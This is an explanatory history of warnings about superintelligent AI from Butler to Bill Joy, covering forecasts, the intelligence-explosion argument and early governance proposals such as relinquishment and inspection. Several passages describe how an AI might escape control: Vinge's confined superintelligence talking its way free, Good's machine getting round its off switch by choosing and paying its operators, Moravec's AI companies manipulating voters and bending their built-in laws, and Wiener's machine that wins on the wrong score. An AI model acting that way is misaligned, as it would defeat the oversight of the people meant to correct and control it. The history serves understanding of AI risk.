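# Early-2000s warnings about advanced AI and the first proposals to govern it

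## What was known and feared about AI before 2000?

Between about 1999 and 2009, a small number of technologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argued that machines might surpass people in general intelligence, and that this could end very badly. Some also proposed treaties, design standards, rules for laboratories or an outright halt. Most of those who asked for controls worked outside mainstream AI research, and several researchers who expected machines to surpass people asked for none. Governments adopted almost none of the proposals. Many of the arguments were much older and dated from the era of room-sized computers.

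### AI around 2000

The best-known AI system of the period was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It could not play checkers. Other working systems, such as software that took dictation or flagged suspicious credit-card payments, were just as narrow. Nobody had a credible plan for building a machine with general intelligence, meaning one able to do most things a person can learn to do.

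AI researchers had also learned to distrust their field's promises. In the mid-1970s the US and British governments cut AI funding sharply after years of confident forecasts had mostly failed to come true. Funding returned in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, but fell again when these proved brittle and expensive to maintain. Researchers called the collapses "AI winters", and by 2000 many of them preferred to call their work machine learning or speech recognition rather than AI. So anyone who warned about superhuman machines in 2000 was addressing a profession that had twice lost funding after making large claims.

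Forecasters had no theory of general intelligence, so they reasoned from hardware. They estimated how much computing a brain does, then projected the improvement in computers forward to find the year they would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil became the best-known users of this method. The British statistician Irving John Good made an early, cruder attempt in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He estimated what a human-level machine would require by counting neurons in the cortex (some ten billion, with perhaps a hundred branches each), and guessed "for what it is worth" that it would arrive in 1978.

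The weak point in forecasts of machine intelligence was the estimate of the brain's computing power. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines. A minority there thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than was generally assumed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the usual rule of thumb, closing a gap of a thousand takes about fifteen years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about fifty. The two minorities therefore differed by roughly 35 years on the hardware alone, and machines that matched the brain's hardware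 would still need the right software. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but he conceded that devising the software would probably take many false starts.

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. A machine that did better physics than the best physicists, and also drafted better contracts and negotiated better treaties, would qualify, but Deep Blue does not because it exceeded people only at chess. Vinge distinguished a weak form, which is a human-like mind running much faster, from a strong form that differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

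An *intelligence explosion* is the conjectured, very rapid improvement of machines that can design better machines. For example, a program as good at programming as the people who wrote it could rewrite itself. The new version would be a better programmer, so the next rewrite would go faster.

A separate pair of terms describes how quickly AI might go from human level to superintelligence. In a *hard takeoff* this happens very quickly. For example, a program might go from matching its engineers to outthinking everyone alive within a week. In a *soft takeoff* it takes years or decades, perhaps because each generation of machines needs new factories before it can build its successor. The difference matters for governance because a legislature can respond to a soft takeoff while it is under way, but rules for a hard takeoff have to exist beforehand.

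The *singularity* was the period's popular name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, illustrated the idea with the experience of science fiction novelists. They had once felt free to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to "an opaque wall across the future" that was uncomfortably close. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but he seems to have meant ordinary technological acceleration.

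An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Examples include an asteroid large enough to kill everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The Second World War does not count, because humanity recovered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2002, so earlier writers did not use it, though several clearly had the idea.

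### The forerunners, and what they proposed

The fear of a machine takeover dates from the Victorian era. In 1863 the satirist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and called for every machine to be destroyed. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophe, reproduces the passage. Later computing pioneers shared Butler's view that people were creating their successors, but mostly did not call for destroying the machines.

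Alan Turing (1951), a founder of computer science, discussed the future of thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He said that such machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, much as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He described this outcome in a few sentences and proposed nothing to prevent it.

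A fuller account of how a machine might do harm came from Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone has put in. Checkers programs already learned from the record of their past games, and after ten to twenty hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmer chose which features of a position to count, but the program adjusted their weights as it learned, and its tactics could surprise him.

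Wiener then raised a problem of speed. To stop a machine in time, an operator must be able to intervene and must know that he needs to. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but still falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory set to maximise output may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

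The other problem was that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Its builders couldn't train it on real wars, so they would use war games. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener therefore advised being quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one "we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His argument doesn't depend on the machine being malicious or self-aware, which makes it harder to dismiss than Turing's.

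Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and he wanted scientists to imagine where their work might lead before rushing to use it. He did not propose laws, inspectors or limits on research. He also reported that some friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and they were right. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, reached master strength in 1983. Forecasts about a narrow task could hold up well, even though Good's predicted date of 1978 for the whole of human intelligence did not.

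Good's best-known contribution is the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (an essay that Vinge and others date to 1965), set it out in a few lines, which unpack as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far outdo any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
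3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its products could do the same in their turn. An explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Machines that can design better machines would not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion. If every generation can design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, capability grows without limit. But if design gets harder as machines improve, so that the gains halve each time from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't settle which of these would happen. Good had considered whether machine intelligence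 had a ceiling in his 1962 essay, and judged it "odds on" that it did not. An editor of the volume added a note to the essay that some scientific problems might be hard enough to delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

Good was not an alarmist, and he opened the later essay by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yet he came back to control more often than any of the others. In 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted there to be, eventually, only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because rival machines might come into conflict. He thought an American and a Soviet machine might even agree to merge. In 1970 he called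 for an association to study the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He also explained that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. These proposals were thin, since Good did not say who would hand a machine to the United Nations or how anyone would give it the right aim.

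*Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) discussed how people might keep control of a machine significantly more intelligent than any human. It appeared in the magazine of the Canadian AI association, so interest in control had reached the profession's own publications by then.

Two years later Vinge argued that control would fail. A legal ban would not work, because advances in AI bring such great economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Confinement would not work either. If you were locked in a house by keepers who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you could surely devise some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one,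 and human competition would favour the dangerous model.

Two of the three arguments rest on competition, so they depend on the assumption that rivals cannot reach an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. Vinge asserted that assumption more than he argued for it. He made a modest suggestion that people could still influence the starting conditions, for instance by working on tools that amplify human intelligence, such as better interfaces and teams of people and computers. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer but admitted that he had not. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and they would still have all of humanity's evolved aggression.

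### Why writers looked to the atomic scientists

People who warned about AI before 2000 described a danger but left almost no ways to deal with it. Writers in 2000, above all Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the physicists who had built the atomic bomb as their model for how scientists should respond to a danger they had created.

The nuclear precedent was attractive because physicists had gone from discovering fission to destroying two cities in under seven years, which made a sudden leap from theory to catastrophe hard to dismiss as science fiction. Some of the people who understood the weapon best were also among the first to warn about it. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago under James Franck urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and predicted an arms race unless nations agreed on controls. A year later the United States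 proposed an international authority over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The history also offered a lesson about timing, since this serious attempt at governance came after the weapon existed. The 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits for recombinant DNA research, was a more encouraging precedent, but its stakes looked smaller.

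The link between thinking machines and the bomb was old. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948) quoted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their new science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He thought they could not suppress it, because others would carry on the work. Vinge said much the same about bans in 1993.

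The comparison with nuclear weapons was weak in ways that mattered for drafting rules. By the time diplomats discussed the bomb, everyone knew it worked, and making one required uranium and very large plants that inspectors could find. In 2000, superintelligence was a conjecture, and its only visible ingredients were programmers and ordinary computers.

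## What did AI researchers themselves predict?

AI and robotics researchers were in the best position to judge whether superintelligence was more than conjecture, and they disagreed. Between 1997 and 2005, a few of them published predicted dates for human-level machines, mostly between 2020 and 2050. They also differed on how to respond. One planned for humanity to retire in comfort. Another continued his research even though he predicted a war that would kill billions of people.

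### Moravec's estimate

Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. Hans Moravec worked at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University, where he tried to get robots to see. He therefore began with the retina, a piece of the nervous system that he could compare directly with his own programs. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from 1999, gave the calculation:

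1. The retina's processing circuitry checks about a million small regions of the image for edges and motion, each about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection. A computer doing the retina's job must therefore execute 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
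3. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that circuitry, so doing the work of the whole brain should take, in round numbers, 100 million MIPS.

Moravec thought a typical PC would have to become at least a million times more powerful, or double in power about twenty times. Computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every two years before that. Twenty doublings would take 20, 30 or 40 years, depending on which rate held. Moravec allowed 30 or 40 years, so his date did not require the pace of the 1990s to last.

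Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the same argument to explain why the field had failed so often. He pointed out that AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS, roughly an insect's brainpower, from 1960 to 1990. Computers got cheaper, but the price of the machines researchers could afford fell just as fast, from $10 million in the 1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. When research machines became more powerful in the 1990s, they began to read text and drive vehicles across country.

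Moravec cited chess as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power, but it is weak evidence. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of AI, funders could speed up progress greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. That sounds wrong, because someone still has to work out what the programs should do.

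Moravec's own estimates had also changed a good deal, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he thought that a trillion operations a second would match the brain, and that a project on the scale of Apollo could build such a machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10 trillion, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* he raised it to 100 trillion, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

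Some of this slippage was due to money, since AI never got funding on the scale of the Apollo program. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year. Software was the bigger unknown. Moravec had no trend line for it, and you can't predict the date of a breakthrough from computer prices. His former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

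### A retirement plan for humanity

Moravec compared the danger from robots to the fate of South America's marsupials, in a passage that Joy (2000) quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us*. When the Panama isthmus joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, with only slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems. Moravec argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, a harm that, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory, does not depend on malice.

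Moravec's remedy was for governments to interfere with the market. They already did so through taxes, and they could use the same power to support people on the output of robots. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, had set out a scheme of this kind in some detail:

- Governments would tax robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age step by step until it approached birth.
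- Robots would never get the vote.
- Lawmakers would require each company's controlling software to include an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, perhaps the whole of corporate law, so that the company would have no desire to cheat.
- "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, and antitrust clauses would make overgrown companies divide.
- Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligent machine would have to give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth.

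This programme is much fuller than anything Turing, Wiener or Good proposed, but it has serious flaws, several of which Moravec pointed out himself. He expected companies to find "creative interpretations of the laws", which would take a period of tuning to correct. He also expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive their companies away, which would press every community to tax less. Most seriously, he thought that companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". The scheme relies on voters to control the companies, so it would largely fail if the companies could manipulate the voters.

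Moravec wanted controls on advanced machines for a transition period, and he welcomed what would come after it. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he called future machines "mind children" and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected "tame" superintelligences to look after people for a while, but thought the future belonged to "wild" ones beyond human constraints.

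### Kurzweil and Warwick

Ray Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for the blind and built a business in speech recognition. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's, yet he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020, about ten years before Moravec's computer would reach the lower figure. Kurzweil's date was earlier because he assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

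Kurzweil expected machines to pass for human in typed conversation by 2029, and people and machines to have largely merged by 2099. He acknowledged dangers, and his book reprinted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, who predicted that people would depend so heavily on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. But Kurzweil looked forward to the merger, which Joy described as a utopia of near immortality, and he later argued against Joy's case for stopping.

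Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was gloomier. His *March of the Machines* (1997) pictures the year 2050 with machines in charge and people working for them. He argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. The analogy is incomplete because animals did not design humans, whereas engineers may have some choice about a machine's goals.

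Warwick urged people to take the threat seriously before they built such machines, but his best-known response was to alter his own body. Surgeons put a chip in his arm in 1998 and connected electrodes to one of his nerves in 2002. He came to argue that people should upgrade themselves to keep up with machines. Like Vinge's idea of amplified humans, this proposal leaves open what would happen to people who were not upgraded.

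### De Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis made the most extreme predictions of the group. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he described his work at Starlab, a Brussels laboratory, on an artificial brain with nearly 100 million neurons. Starlab went bankrupt that June, according to Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*, and he moved to Utah State University.

De Garis coined "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine of godlike intelligence. In a 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, he estimated that the brain processes about 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. A handheld device that stored one bit on each atom might process 10<sup>40</sup>, and a machine the size of an asteroid 10<sup>52</sup>, which is a trillion trillion trillion times the brain's rate. The machine figures are estimates of what physics might allow. De Garis admitted that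 such a machine would still need the right circuits, which neuroscience had not yet identified.

He worried about what people would do to one another as well as about the machines. De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, a manuscript of the book he published in 2005, predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who do not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

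1. Nobody can be certain that artilects would treat people well. They might regard us as we regard mosquitoes.
2. The only way to reduce the risk to zero is never to build them.
3. Terrans would therefore think it justifiable to kill millions of Cosmists in order to save billions of people.
4. They would have to strike before the artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose.
5. Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves.

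The result would be a war in the second half of the 21st century with billions of dead, which he called "gigadeath". He got the number by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). He chose these three wars because they were unusually deadly, and no war since 1945 has come near the line. His other evidence was that audiences at his talks split about evenly on whether humanity should build artilects, when he had expected nine in ten to say no. But people who attend talks about artificial brains are not a representative sample of humanity.

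De Garis described himself as publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. He thought never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy", but that humanity should have the chance to stop. He did not want to stop yet, because he expected 30 or 40 years of useful household robots first. He called for an early public debate, and later for philosophers to develop an "artilect ethics". He did not propose a law or a limit on research. Like Vinge, he expected competition to defeat any such restriction, since neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. By 2008 he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 small neural networks.

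Other researchers were unimpressed. Fandom's *Hugo de Garis* reports that the AI researcher Chris Malcolm called the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories", and that even Warwick compared it to the *Terminator* films.

### What students read

Most students learned AI from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The first edition (1995) closed with a short section headed "What if we do succeed?" Russell and Norvig took the idea from a David Lodge novel, in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right, and none of them has thought about it. Russell and Norvig suggested that the question could confuse AI researchers in the same way. They mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion.

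The second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003) had a longer section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. Russell and Norvig listed six risks, including unemployment, loss of privacy and the end of the human race. They observed that any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but that with AI the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself. They thought researchers would have a moral duty to redirect their work if the harm looked likely to outweigh the good, but they did not call for legislation.

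By 2003, the standard AI textbook discussed the possibility of human extinction. The discussion took up a few pages near the end of a book of more than a thousand, but it's hard to argue that the field had never heard of the idea.

### Why most researchers were not worried

The critics had a good case against the forecasts, and their strongest argument concerned software. In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but denied that software was. Programs had grown slower and more bloated as processors got faster, and large ones remained brittle. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as superintelligent robots were about to take over. Even a million times more computing power would not bring anyone much closer to creating a mind if nobody could write a reliable word processor.

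De Garis unintentionally supplied some evidence for this view. He wrote in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to his estimate of the brain's processing rate but were far from intelligent by human standards.

Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and had founded a robot company, doubted that faster computers would be enough. In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, he asked why robots and simulated creatures still seemed so much less alive than animals. He suggested that researchers might have a few settings wrong, too little computing power, or models that were too simple. Or they might be missing a principle of living systems that nobody had yet thought of.

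Moravec had considered this possibility. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that it would gain support if robots still lacked a specific animal or human skill once their computers were as powerful as a whole brain. He saw no evidence yet of a missing principle, but there could hardly have been any. Robots ran on computers no more powerful than a good PC, and by his own figures the PCs of 1999 fell short even of a goldfish's brain, so neither side could win the argument by experiment in 2000.

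Brooks also thought the takeover story was wrong about people. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he predicted that people would build robotic technology into their own bodies and so stay ahead of any pure robot.

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected on different grounds. Joy recalled hearing him tell Kurzweil in 1998 that people could not become robots or fuse with them, because robots couldn't be conscious. His reasons went back to a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the book to pass back good answers, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so it doesn't understand anything either, however fast it runs.

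If Searle is right, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without understanding anything about chess. A lack of understanding would not by itself stop a machine from taking over a power grid either. Searle's argument does count against Kurzweil's hope of living on inside a computer, but it doesn't rule out the dangers that Wiener and Moravec described.

Lanier and Brooks gave good reasons to distrust the dates, and most of their colleagues seem to have distrusted them too. David McAllester, an AI researcher quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, wrote that most academic computer scientists dismiss any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to admit that nobody can predict the date, and recalled McCarthy's answer, "between five and five hundred years from now". That range is a poor basis for a treaty, but because it starts at five years, it isn't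 a reason for complacency either.

### Did leading AI researchers call for governance?

Later accounts sometimes suggest that leading AI researchers called for governance in these years. Here is what each of them did and asked for.

| Name | Work at the time | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robotics researcher | Taxes, built-in laws and police clauses during the transition, then human withdrawal |
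| Kurzweil | Inventor and entrepreneur | Continued progress towards a merger with machines |
| Warwick | Professor of cybernetics | Caution, and upgraded humans |
| De Garis | Builder of artificial brains | Public debate now, and a choice about stopping later |
| Russell and Norvig | AI researchers and textbook authors | Attention to ethics from researchers |
| Brooks | Robotics researcher and laboratory director | No controls on superhuman AI |
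| Lanier | Computer scientist, virtual reality | No controls on superhuman AI |
| Searle | Philosopher | No controls on superhuman AI |

Only Moravec proposed laws, and he meant them for an economy he expected decades later. De Garis came closest to sounding an alarm, but he was marginal in AI and opposed a halt. Russell and Norvig, who were as mainstream as anyone in the field, asked for less than the others who took the danger seriously.

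*AI Researchers On AI Risk* is a useful check because it was written to show that eminent researchers do worry about superintelligence. Apart from Turing and Good, almost everyone on its list is there for statements made after 2005. The exception is Moravec, listed for a book in which he embraces the machines as humanity's heirs. The post includes anyone with strong views on either a near-term singularity or extreme risk, so its list mixes people who looked forward to superhuman machines with people who feared them. The claim about leading researchers is mistaken in the same way, because several of them expected machines to surpass people but hardly any wanted governments to act at the time. The best-known demand for limits came from Joy, who called himself "more a computer architect than a scientist" and had never worked in AI.

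## What did Bill Joy propose in 2000?

Joy published his article in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine better known for promoting technology. He had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became a standard in universities, and had helped design three families of microprocessor, so it was hard to dismiss him as a Luddite. Markoff (2000), who reported on the article the day it went on sale, called him "an unlikely prophet". Joy proposed *relinquishment*, an agreement by humanity not to develop certain technologies and not to pursue some of the knowledge behind them.

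### An argument by elimination

The article is long and personal, with digressions on *Star Trek*, Joy's grandmother and a Woody Allen film. Without these, the argument runs as follows:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics share a dangerous property, which is that their products can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but one engineered virus can become billions.
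2. Misusing them will soon take nothing but knowledge. A nuclear weapon needs rare materials and a large plant, whereas a designer plague might need one laboratory and one angry biologist.
3. Companies are developing them for profit and in competition with one another. Nobody makes money by publicizing the dangers.
4. Neither escape nor defence will work. Colonists who fled into space would leave most people behind and might take the problem with them, and a defensive shield would be as dangerous as the thing it guarded against.
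5. The only realistic course left is to limit the most dangerous technologies, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The argument is most convincing for genetic engineering, since viruses already copy themselves. For nanotechnology, Joy feared "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. He expected the enabling breakthrough within twenty years. The same fear had once depressed the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel for months, but he came to think such machines were much harder to build than they sound. Toth-Fejel (2000) pointed out in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half-century since von Neumann described one.

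Robots fit the argument less well, because Joy thought superhuman robots would require computers a million times more powerful than the PCs of 2000, as well as knowledge. The danger also differed. In Moravec's comparison with the marsupials, people lose out to robots through ordinary business competition, without anyone misusing the robots. Joy worried both about misuse by a few extreme individuals and about replacement by machines that almost everyone had welcomed, and he offered one remedy for both.

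Joy based his date for intelligent robots, 2030, on how long he expected computer chips to keep improving. Until 1999 he had expected them to stop improving in about 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that circuits made from individual molecules were now practical, and he concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years. He assumed that computers that powerful would be enough for what Moravec and Kurzweil had described, and called it "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a species of them.

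After twenty years of trying to make computers reliable, with little success, Joy also concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things. Lanier took the same unreliability as a reason not to worry. They disagreed about whether a machine has to be reliable before it can be powerful, though many computers already sold were both powerful and unreliable.

Joy dismissed defences too quickly. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularized nanotechnology, had suggested an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would find and destroy rogue replicators. Joy answered that it might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He then said, without giving examples, that shields against genetic engineering and robotics face similar difficulties. But vaccines are shields against viruses, and they seldom harm the patient. Joy's case for relinquishment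 depended on ruling out every alternative, so this gap mattered, and both Kurzweil and More built their replies on it.

### How relinquishment would work

Joy cited the abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explained that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them does the hard part for its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned the choice into international law. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help to build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

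For the new technologies he sketched a scheme with several parts:

- Inspectors would check that countries and companies were complying, much as they would for biological weapons but on "an unprecedented scale".
- They would do so in cyberspace as well as at laboratories and factories.
- Companies would have to let inspectors see what they were doing. Since this would expose trade secrets, governments would presumably offer them new forms of protection for intellectual property.
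- Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath. Joy cited Hans Bethe, a senior physicist from the wartime bomb project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.
- They would also have to report violations, "even at high personal cost".
- A standing forum would take up the dangers, on the model of the Pugwash conferences, where people had met since 1957 to discuss arms control. Joy thought Pugwash had started about fifteen years too late. He had already asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to extend its work with Pugwash to the new technologies.

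Joy predicted that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom, and he thought they should accept that loss. He did not list the technologies to give up, or say who would choose them, who would employ the inspectors or what would happen to a country that refused to take part. He asked engineers to risk their careers by speaking out but suggested no legal protection for those who did. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile from that October, Dixon (2000) found little practical in the article beyond relinquishment itself. This is a bit harsh, given the material on verification, but turning Joy's sketch into a treaty would have required settling almost everything in it.

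Hardly any of the scheme is specific to AI. It has no rule about what an intelligent machine may do, how anyone should test one or who should be able to switch it off. Most strangely, it sets no limits on hardware, even though Joy believed that faster chips would make superhuman robots possible, and chip factories are large, expensive and easy to find. He designed chips for a living, and he wrote that he felt "very uncomfortable" about helping to build the tools that might replace our species.

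### How well does the comparison with weapons hold up?

Joy himself recognized much of the difficulty. He wrote that nuclear technology in 1945 separated reasonably well into civil and military uses, and that other countries could detect a test by measuring the radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide this way. His general rule was that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Under that rule, limits on AI would be hard to verify, because a program that learned to route telephone calls might have used the same methods as one that was becoming dangerous.

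The biological precedent was also much worse than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. All this was public knowledge when Joy wrote, but he did not mention it.

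The convention also had no inspectors, so the verification regime that Joy proposed to enlarge did not exist. Diplomats had been negotiating one since 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect American companies' confidential information. Joy had hoped to remove this same obstacle with new protection for intellectual property.

Joy could have replied that the Soviet breach is a reason to have inspectors. The chemical convention did have inspectors, who by 2000 were visiting sites around the world. He could also have said that the American decision made sense even if the Soviets cheated, because the United States was still better off not inventing weapons for others to copy. That is a good argument about anthrax but hard to extend to AI. The United States gave up very little in 1969, because it kept its nuclear weapons as a deterrent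 and lost nothing that a company could sell. A country that gave up AI would lose an industry and possibly a military advantage.

Joy's other lesson from the bomb was about momentum, and here the comparison is stronger. The physicists at Los Alamos started work because they feared a German bomb. When Germany surrendered, some of them wondered whether to stop, but Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing. The first test was only weeks away, and Joy suspected that they carried on mainly because they were so close. If so, people can finish a dangerous project after their reason for starting it has gone, whether they are building a bomb or software.

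### The Stanford debate

On 1 April 2000, less than three weeks after the article went on sale, Joy defended it at a Stanford University symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The organizer was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Foresight Institute's *Controversial Spiritual Robots debate now online* lists nine participants: Hofstadter, Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec; the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle; John Holland and John Koza, who had both worked on using simulated evolution to produce computer programs; Kevin Kelly of *Wired*; and the astronomer Frank Drake.

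The fullest description of the panel, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, comes from someone in the audience of 700 to 800 people. According to this account, Hofstadter admitted to stacking the panel, leaving out people like Searle because he did not want to spend the day on whether machines can be conscious. The panelists therefore disagreed about what to do rather than what was possible, and Joy was nearly alone in arguing for restraint.

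Joy's sharpest exchange was with Merkle, who argued that responsible people had to get to nanotechnology first because otherwise somebody with a worse view of the world would. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle evaded the question. Racing ahead to build defences is sensible if defence is easier than attack, but if attack is easier, every advance makes the world more dangerous, even those made by responsible people.

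Later Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software in case it harmed the world. Everyone laughed except Joy. Half an hour after that, according to the same witness, Kurzweil conceded that pressing ahead on everything would probably be naive and that some caution was wise. The witness clearly sympathized with Joy, so the concession may have been smaller than this account suggests, but Kurzweil also argued for limited caution in print later that year.

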